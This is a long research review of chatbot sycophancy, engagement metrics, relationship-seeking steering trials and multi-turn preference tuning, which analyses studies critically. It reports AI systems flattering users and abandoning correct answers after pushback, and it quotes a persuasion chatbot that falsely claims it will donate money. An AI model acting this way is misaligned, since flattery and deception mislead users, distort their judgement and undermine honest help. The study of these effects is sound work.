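OpenAI also measured approval too early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A user encouraged to send an angry email may like the reply but regret the email a week later.

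Averages can also hide serious failures. If an update raises satisfaction ratings by 0.02 points in 99% of conversations and lowers them by 0.5 points in the other 1%, the average still rises by about 0.015. A sycophantic reply may not lower the rating even where it does harm, because the user may welcome it.

An A/B test also measures only the difference from the current version, which in this case may have been a poor standard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. These included the late-March version, which OpenAI went back to and kept for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the trouble they describe over that spring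 and summer.

OpenAI now promises to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. Lambert is more sympathetic to the original decision. He points out that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that the testers' doubts had to be weighed against many good scores. Nobody has published how often such doubts turn out to be unfounded, so one bad launch is weak evidence for a general rule of trusting testers over metrics. But the testers were responding to something the metrics didn't measure, and OpenAI could have delayed the release until it had a test for it.

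### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the third experiment, they were also 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic model again.

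The live study compared two extremes, though. Cheng and colleagues told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to their 2025 preprint of the same title. Neither model weighed the case on its merits, so the result shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over fair advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

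In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to cite objective advice. In another of the paper's experiments, with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. It seems people can like a sycophantic chatbot better without thinking it gives better information, a distinction that a single thumbs-up can't record.

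But more flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without instructions (the baseline) with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions with one of these four versions. The objective version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and also scored lower for respect and trust. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline on any of these measures.

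Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants rated a model instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary model. The 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, some after talking to the ordinary model and some after talking to the more sycophantic one.

These results suggest that approval rises as a chatbot becomes more agreeable, but only up to a point that ordinary models may already have reached. That would fit the GPT-4o case if the update was still below that point for users in the A/B tests but past it for the people who complained. Most users may also have liked the update throughout, with only a vocal minority objecting. OpenAI has the data to settle this but hasn't released it.

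### What sycophantic answers do to judgement

In the live study by Cheng and colleagues, participants who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In an experiment that varied tone separately from agreement, a warm tone had no significant effect on either judgement, so agreement seems to have mattered more than friendliness. But both models were slanted, so these differences could come partly from the critical model making people doubt themselves.

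Conlon and Schwardmann found more encouraging results in a study with a control group that made the same decisions without AI. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. The ordinary model then gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected AI advice to push people further apart. The more sycophantic model brought people together less than the ordinary one but didn't push them apart compared with the control group. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts that come with it.

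The studies' results probably differ because of their tasks as well as their controls. Someone deciding how to split a sum of money has less to lose by changing their mind than someone who has fallen out with a friend. The harm may also occur outside the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, which ratings of single replies would not have detected.

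### What user feedback can still catch

OpenAI reasonably defends the thumbs signal as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Users can tell when they asked for one thing and got another, and the Chai experiments also got better results by avoiding bad replies than by looking for excellent ones. Users can also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth, but a developer can check a sample of the complaints for real faults. Praise needs more checking, because users can give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer as well as a correct one.

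Written feedback helped to end the episode. Users complained almost at once, and ChatGPT told one who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Asking people directly about sycophancy may also reveal it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, people rated a deliberately sycophantic chatbot 2.3 standard deviations above a less sycophantic one. General questions are less sensitive. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a technical problem with two chatbots and rated them similarly on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability, although one was much more sycophantic. One participant noticed that the more sycophantic chatbot "just validated my ideas" but wondered whether the prompts were to blame.

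Developers can also test for sycophancy without asking users, by changing what the user seems to want and checking whether the answer changes. For example, two bakers with the same flat sourdough loaf might ask for help, one suggesting a longer rise and the other a shorter one. Both should get the same advice. Naveed and Fain ran several published tests, many of them built this way, on their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

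| Test result (%) | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50 | 78 | 94 | 94 |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20 | 50 | 59 | 72 |
| Sides with both parties when each describes the same conflict | 19 | 25 | 41 | 63 |
| Gives warmer feedback when the user likes the work (50 = no effect) | 65 | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| Answers correctly after repeated pushback | 82 | 60 | 45 | 9 |

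The two sycophantic versions validated users equally often but differed greatly in how readily they gave up correct answers, so a single sycophancy score wouldn't capture both behaviors. One of them was right only 9% of the time after pushback, yet people rated it as highly as the baseline. But they had talked to it about policy opinions, so they had little chance to catch factual mistakes. The objective version's instructions may have made it colder as well as less agreeable, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the two effects. Testing a version that disagreed warmly would help to do so.

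After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Anthropic has since measured sycophancy in real conversations with Claude. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two subjects that stood out, according to 2026 figures that Willison quotes.

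A developer can lose some users' approval by releasing a model that passes such tests. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in a message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

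## Whether engagement lasts: a four-week randomised trial

Some users missed GPT-4o's warmth when a cooler model replaced it, but their complaints can't show whether warmth keeps its appeal for most people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a warmer or more reserved version of the same chatbot every weekday for four weeks. People found the warmer versions much more engaging at first, but most of that advantage had gone by the twentieth conversation, though their attachment to the chatbot didn't fade in the same way.

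### Turning one trait up and down

The trait that Kirk and colleagues varied was how far the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and takes a friend's interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes text:

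h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, v is the vector and λ is the strength. The trial used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and negative values make it more reserved.

To find the vector v, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding version. They trained v on these pairs with a loss much like DPO's, without changing the model's weights. This wasn't preference tuning in the usual sense, because the pairs were labelled by which reply was more relationship-seeking, not by which one people liked.

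Prompting would have been simpler than steering, but users can override a prompt by asking for a different manner. When simulated users did this, prompted models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model's score changed by less than 0.25.

In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at different steering strengths (λ). Raters found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, but their ratings of its coherence, clarity and grammar showed no significant trend. Most benchmark scores also stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's across the range of λ used in the trial. Differences in appeal between the warmer and cooler versions therefore didn't come from differences in coherence.

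As well as changing warmth, the vector raised scores on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of strengths, but some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking could come from flattery.

### Twenty conversations

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the five strengths, to personal or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted 5–10 minutes, after which the participant rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so comparisons between one session and twenty are weaker evidence than comparisons between strengths.

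The main results compare the two positive strengths with the two negative ones and leave out the unsteered model. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points.

The ratings gap narrowed from both sides. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the 19 sessions after the first. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points over the same period. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people rating the relationship-avoiding versions more highly, which a developer who tracked only users of a warm chatbot would miss.

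However, the relationship-seeking versions were still ahead at the end. If both trends continued in a straight line, the reserved versions would catch up after about 12 more sessions, but the trial can't show whether that would happen. People may also have got used to their chatbot and started rating it closer to the middle of the scale. Offering everyone a choice between two versions in the final week would have shown whether they still preferred the warmer one.

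The two kinds of model differed in helpfulness by only 0.22 points, with a 95% interval from −1.85 to 2.29, and the difference didn't change significantly over the month. People seem to have tired of the warm manner without changing their minds about how useful the chatbot was.

People liked a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 best and rated the strongest setting lower. Kirk and colleagues also used a model judge to score 100 chat models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model had a strength of about 0.28. Models became more relationship-seeking over the period, moving towards the level that people in the trial liked best.

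### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing a game that has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting through what they call separation distress, asking people each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

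The table gives the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
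| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, while people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Both changes were faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that how much people wanted the chatbot no longer matched how much they liked it. But most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than an attachment that had been growing all month.

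The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. But people with the most reserved version also said goodbye often, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions didn't differ significantly overall.

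Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their individual scores rose or fell, because averages can't show whether the same people liked the chatbot less and wanted it more.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency. That label is strong, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped by one point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot. Liking and wanting also tended to move together. If they had been unrelated, about 28% of people (68.2% × 41.1%) would have been in that group. Still, distress rose for more than half of the people whose liking fell.

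Warmth made this pattern more common. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed it. The difference was larger between warm conversations about personal matters and reserved ones about politics, at about one more person for every 11.

A single engagement score would hide these differences. If attachment brings people back, a retention rate doesn't distinguish someone who keeps returning but enjoys it less each week from someone who enjoys every conversation. Enjoyment ratings do, but they don't measure attachment.

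According to the published summary of *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen presents the findings as evidence of "addiction-like patterns". This overstates the results. Engagement ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points out of 100, and the strongest setting put people off, whereas Kirk and colleagues note that a larger dose of an addictive substance typically deepens dependence.

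The trial also could not measure whether people would have come back without being paid. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, so the 91% completion rate is only weak evidence of the chatbot's appeal. Payment did at least keep bored users in the sample, unlike in the Chai experiments.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did check what people did once the payments stopped. One group talked to a companion chatbot as a daily task, and a control group played word games. At follow-up, 14 of 65 chatbot users said they had continued after the study, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. Only six people were still using the chatbot. These are self-reports about one chatbot, but they are a reason not to infer too much from sadness at the end of a paid study.

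### Engagement without better wellbeing

Growing attachment to a chatbot would not be a concern if it came from the chatbot doing people good. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was therefore large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect.

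People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by 2.5 points out of 100. This difference also shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had only one session, so the personal conversations didn't necessarily do harm. The political group seems to have improved by 0.09 standard deviations relative to the single-session group. But the paper gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for this figure, which isn't centred on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.

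Other research leaves the question of harm open. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. But the study observed existing habits rather than assigning people a chatbot, and people who are already withdrawing from others may be more likely to seek out an AI companion.

### Do other trials find the same decline?

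In later trials, ratings also changed with repeated use, but not always in the same direction. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. People given the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral version. They also consistently found the conversations more helpful. As in the four-week trial, the versions did not differ in their effects on emotional wellbeing.

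Participants' growing sense of being understood is hard to reconcile with the decline Kirk and colleagues found, especially as their steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. One possibility is that people tire of simulated friendship sooner than they tire of agreement. Someone who brings a new dilemma each time may continue to welcome support, while a chatbot's jokes and claims about its own life soon become familiar. The trials also used different models, topics and questions, so this is only a guess.

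In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. All but one version of the chatbot drew on personal information about the user. With every version, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and more useful, by between 0.12 and 0.19 standard deviations per session. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were didn't change.

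A chatbot's ratings can therefore rise without anyone improving it, which is another reason to collect ratings of the tuned and untuned versions at the same time. The results also suggest that contextual appropriateness may be a steadier measure than usefulness over short periods. Five days may be too short for people to get bored, so an early rise could still be followed by the slow decline in engagement found over four weeks.

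Behaviour and ratings can also move in opposite directions. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used an emotional-support chatbot called PAIR for two weeks. Average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, and people used it about as often, but their messages became 4.3% shorter each day. At that rate, a message on the last day would be over 40% shorter than one on the first. A developer who measured engagement by how much people wrote would have seen it fall steeply.

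### What this means for preference tuning

Kirk and colleagues argue that short-term preferences, like those used in training, "systematically overestimate people's long-term approval" of relationship-seeking behaviour. In the trial, this was true of the size of the warm version's advantage. A developer who relied on the first session would have expected an 11-point lead in engagement, almost three times the lead that remained at the end. But people rated the warm version higher in the first session and still did in the twentieth. A developer who used short-term preferences would choose the wrong model only if the reserved version later overtook the warm one, or if the developer counted attachment as a harm.

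The trial also changed one trait directly and did not show that preference tuning would change it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by much the same team, provides some of the missing evidence. It used DPO to tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ratings that people around the world had given to chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to the tuned and original models without knowing which was which. They rated the model tuned on everyone's preferences 4.3 points higher out of 100 than the original, and a version adapted to each person 5.8 points higher. Meta had already preference-tuned the original, so these gains came from further tuning.

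Tuning also made the models more relationship-seeking, by 0.63 points on a 10-point scale, and more sycophantic, by 0.50. People favoured both traits, even after the researchers adjusted for the tuned models' longer replies. This makes the worry about short-term preferences more plausible, because tuning strengthened a trait whose appeal faded in the four-week trial.

Warmth, however, explains only a small part of the tuned models' advantage. Each extra point of relationship-seeking went with a rating 1.1 points higher, so an increase of 0.63 would correspond to about 0.7 points. The same calculation gives about 2.2 points for more specific answers. These figures are rough because they come from correlations and the comparison groups differ slightly. But they suggest that the tuned models could keep most of their lead even if people stopped caring about warmth, provided that specific answers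 stayed useful. Helpfulness ratings were stable in the four-week trial, which gives some reason to expect that specific answers would stay useful.

The *PRISM-X* ratings came from a single sitting, averaging 52 minutes, so they can't show whether the lead lasts. Even in that sitting, people rated the model tuned on everyone's preferences higher than the original but wrote no more to it, although they did write more to the personalised version.

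*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) gives a practical reason why developers keep relying on quick judgements. They rarely learn whether a conversation later helped with the user's problem, and such feedback is too slow and infrequent to be a convenient training signal. A month may also be too short to detect some harms. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. Asking them whether they liked the AI's replies would probably not have revealed the loss.

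## Whether better conversation shows up in task results

People can enjoy a conversation that gets them no closer to what they wanted. Task results offer a separate check, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how pleasant the chatbot was. The best-known study of this kind, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025), found that chat models do much worse at a task when the user explains it bit by bit than all at once.

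### Explaining a task bit by bit

Laban and Hayashi took 600 instructions from existing tests of six tasks, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school maths problems. They split each instruction into "shards" that together contain the same information. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

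In the sharded version, the user starts by asking how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60 and that some melt. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours, and must then abandon that answer when it learns about the melting.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per message, whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so an early wrong guess carried no penalty in itself.

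The paper's summary reports a fall from 90% to 65% across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. In the detailed results, the average over all models and tasks falls from about 66% to 39%. It starts lower because even the best models scored poorly on two tasks, captioning tables and summarising documents. The rewording doesn't explain the fall, since models given all the shards in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

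Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score over ten attempts at the same instruction, which is close to its best. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model always solves nine problems out of ten when it gets the full instructions, but averages 60% when it gets them in shards. If it now always solves six problems and always fails four, it has lost aptitude. If it solves each of the original nine on six or seven attempts out of ten, it has lost only reliability.

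On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving about 50 points between a model's best and worst attempts. Users could still notice a large loss of ability, because aptitude reflects a model's best attempts. On a task with right or wrong answers, a model that drops from ten successes in ten to five in ten keeps an aptitude of 100. Removing the randomness from the models' word choices still left unreliability at around 30 points.

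Because splitting an instruction into many tiny pieces may seem unfair, Laban and Hayashi also divided 31 instructions into two to eight shards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even with two shards. Translation was an exception, probably because a model can translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones.

### Is preference training to blame?

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that preference training may teach models to guess when a request is vague, because it usually rewards each reply on its own and a complete answer looks more helpful than a question.

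Some of Laban and Hayashi's results fit this explanation. In code and maths conversations, models averaged 31% when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64% when they waited until the last fifth. Preference tuning often makes replies longer, and longer replies went with lower scores. Among conversations between the same model and user about the same instruction, those with the shortest replies averaged 41% and those with the longest 36%.

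But the study compares different finished models, not one model before and after preference tuning, so the habit could come from SFT if most of its examples give an answer right away. The timing figures are also only correlations, and models may guess early on some problems because those problems look easier than they are.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the lost performance to the simulated users, who don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. A real person who heard "three hours" would probably mention the melting straight away. Rewriting users' messages to make their intent clearer recovered much of the loss.

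Unclear messages can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment by Laban and Hayashi, the user restated every piece of the instructions in a final message. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when the same information came in a single opening message. The final message gave the model all the information in one place, so its own earlier replies probably lowered its score.

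### Newer models and better training

Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average accuracy loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the test to questions that require several facts, with a search system to find them. The highest-scoring model, 5.6 Luna, still lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match a reference answer.

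Evidence from ordinary follow-up questions is harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, but the follow-ups may have been harder. Sharding avoids this problem by keeping the task the same. In *ToolTurns*, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups, but the judge didn't see tool results from earlier requests and may have marked down answers that relied on them.

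Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method for training a model to hold back while information is missing, then answer as it would have answered the full instruction. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on sharded tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model evidently had the ability already, but the result doesn't show which stage of training had stopped it from using that ability.

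### Rewarding a reply for what follows

CollabLLM changes the reward itself. For each reply that the chat model might give, a second model plays the user, with a goal in mind, and continues the conversation for a turn or more. The reply's reward is its expected score over these possible futures:

reward(m) = E[ R(conversation so far, m, simulated future) ]

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

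Here m is the reply, and E is the average over simulated continuations of the conversation. The task score measures the final result, such as whether the code works. The second term penalises conversations that give the user too much to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The last term is a model judge's score for qualities such as interactivity.

In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also deletes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. Another first asks what the user prefers. The program scored higher with a judge of immediate helpfulness, but the question scored higher on the forward-looking reward and led to code that passed every test.

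Wu and colleagues also trained versions of their model on different rewards for a document-editing task. Versions whose reward took later turns into account produced better documents with less text than versions whose reward scored only the immediate reply. This is the most direct support for the idea that single-turn rewards cause the problem, because the versions differed in their reward. But it comes from one task with simulated users.

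The main experiments started from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used the reward to select conversations for SFT and to label pairs for DPO. They also trained the SFT version further with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and continued DPO on newly simulated conversations (online DPO).

| Version | Documents (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Maths correct | Interactivity on documents (0–100) |
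|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| SFT, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average relative improvement of online DPO over the original model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains are 1.8 points for documents, 2 for code and 4 for maths. With 200 maths problems, 4 points is eight more correct answers, which could be due to chance. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward included it. PPO, which started from the SFT version, improved documents and code but did slightly worse on maths.

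Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowdworkers each write a document over at least eight turns with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. CollabLLM users were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with the original model. 57% of them rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of the original model's users. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The experiment is better evidence than the simulations, although the writers judged their own documents and none of them used the SFT version.

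That complaint matches a test on unfamiliar material. The researchers gave the coding-trained version questions, some of them ambiguous, about short passages. It correctly asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. Wu and colleagues describe this as maintaining high accuracy, which seems generous. At these rates, the training does more harm than good unless at least a third of users' questions are ambiguous.

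### Feelings expressed and dollars donated

*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to conversations that have no correct answer. One chatbot gave emotional support in Chinese, and another tried to persuade people to donate up to $2 to charity. The researchers defined engagement by the outcome, which was whether the simulated user had fully expressed their negative thoughts and feelings by the end of a support conversation, and the size of the donation for persuasion.

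To build preference pairs, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several replies at a given point, continues the conversation from each, and credits the replies that lead to success. They then trained a model on the pairs with DPO and compared it with the SFT model over 128 simulated conversations per task.

| Measure | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Support conversations that succeeded | 64.1% | 80.5% |
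| Turns in a successful support conversation | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Average donation | $0.58 | $1.29 |
| Turns in a successful persuasion conversation | 18.7 | 18.8 |

Conversations were no longer after DPO, so a developer who measured engagement by length, as in the Chai experiments, would have missed these gains.

Two people also compared 160 pairs for each task. When they disagreed with the label from the search, they had often called the pair a tie. In one pair, a user says they enjoy drawing. One reply asks about a happy memory of drawing, and the other suggests setting aside time to draw. Both are reasonable, and Wang and colleagues explain the ties by saying that an annotator can't know which reply will lead the user to open up ten turns later. If they're right, asking annotators to be more careful wouldn't help. The search could also have separated equally good replies by luck, since it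 simulated just one user response to each reply.

Judging a chatbot by task results can also reward bad behaviour. In one published pair of replies from a persuasion task, the preferred reply begins "I think I will donate $2" and asks the user to do the same, although the chatbot has no money to donate. The other reply, "You're welcome!", is less persuasive but isn't a lie. Donations measure whether persuasion worked, so a developer who also cares about honesty has to measure it separately.

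There is little evidence from real people. Five volunteers used the support chatbots for a week, and supportiveness ratings across their 19 usable conversations averaged 7.4 for the DPO version and 7.0 for the SFT version. Three research assistants also preferred the DPO version, although an appendix table shows the opposite, probably because its labels are swapped. Nobody tested the persuasion chatbot on people who had money to donate.

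### What conversational tuning costs

Tuning a model to talk better might make it worse at something else. Çalık and Akkus (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* by tuning three existing chat models on about 11,000 DPO pairs. Llama 3 70B wrote both replies in each pair, one casual and one formal, and the researchers labelled the casual one as preferred. They also collected 2,000 votes on which replies seemed more human-like.

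| Model | Votes for tuned version | Change on IFEval | Average change on five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.6% | −9.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5% | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 79.6% | −9.3 | +1.1 |

The clearest drop was on IFEval, the instruction-following test. The drop seems avoidable with DPO, because Olmo 3's IFEval score rose slightly. It probably comes from training on pairs that always favour a casual reply, which teaches a model to be casual even when the user has asked for something stricter.

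The other benchmark results look reassuring, but some scores were already too low to fall much. Llama scored only 1.2 on one science test before tuning, and Qwen scored exactly zero on maths both before and after, which is more likely to reflect a scoring fault than its ability.

The votes are also limited evidence because voters judged whether replies seemed human, not whether they were useful, and most voters were high-school students who weren't native English speakers. In one sample, the preferred reply describes advice from the model's grandmother, which sounds human, but many users wouldn't want a chatbot to make up relatives.

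Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained the original LLaMA 7B with SFT, then applied several preference methods. They also tested best-of-N selection from 16 SFT replies. A model judge compared each reply with a reference answer. The table gives results on one set of unfamiliar prompts, mostly as the percentage of replies judged at least as good as the reference.

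| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Guidance when refusing | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.5 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 60.2 |
| Best-of-N | 62.6 | 33.5 | 20.2 | 68.9 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 25.6 | 63.2 | 91.7 |

DPO did best on every measure except conciseness, where it did worst. Janiak and colleagues use "proactivity" to mean whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers safer guidance, which is different from the initiative CollabLLM aims for. The safety gains can't be credited to the preference methods alone, because those methods used safety data that the SFT model wasn't trained on.

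Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO best balances brevity with guidance, but their tables are inconsistent on brevity. For the same prompts at a lower sampling temperature, one table implies that 58% of PPO's replies were at least as concise as the reference, and another implies 17%. The judge also agreed with people on conciseness only 63% of the time. The finding that DPO's replies are long is more consistent, and their length could matter in multi-turn tasks, where Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies were associated with worse results.

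### Why gains are hard to compare across tasks

Every task needs its own measure of success, and these measures have no common unit, so a one-point gain in BLEU can't be directly compared with a one-point gain on a maths test or an extra 50 cents donated to charity. Relative gains don't solve this, because the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting score. Maths contributed most to CollabLLM's average gain of 18.5% partly because the comparison model solved only an eighth of the maths problems.

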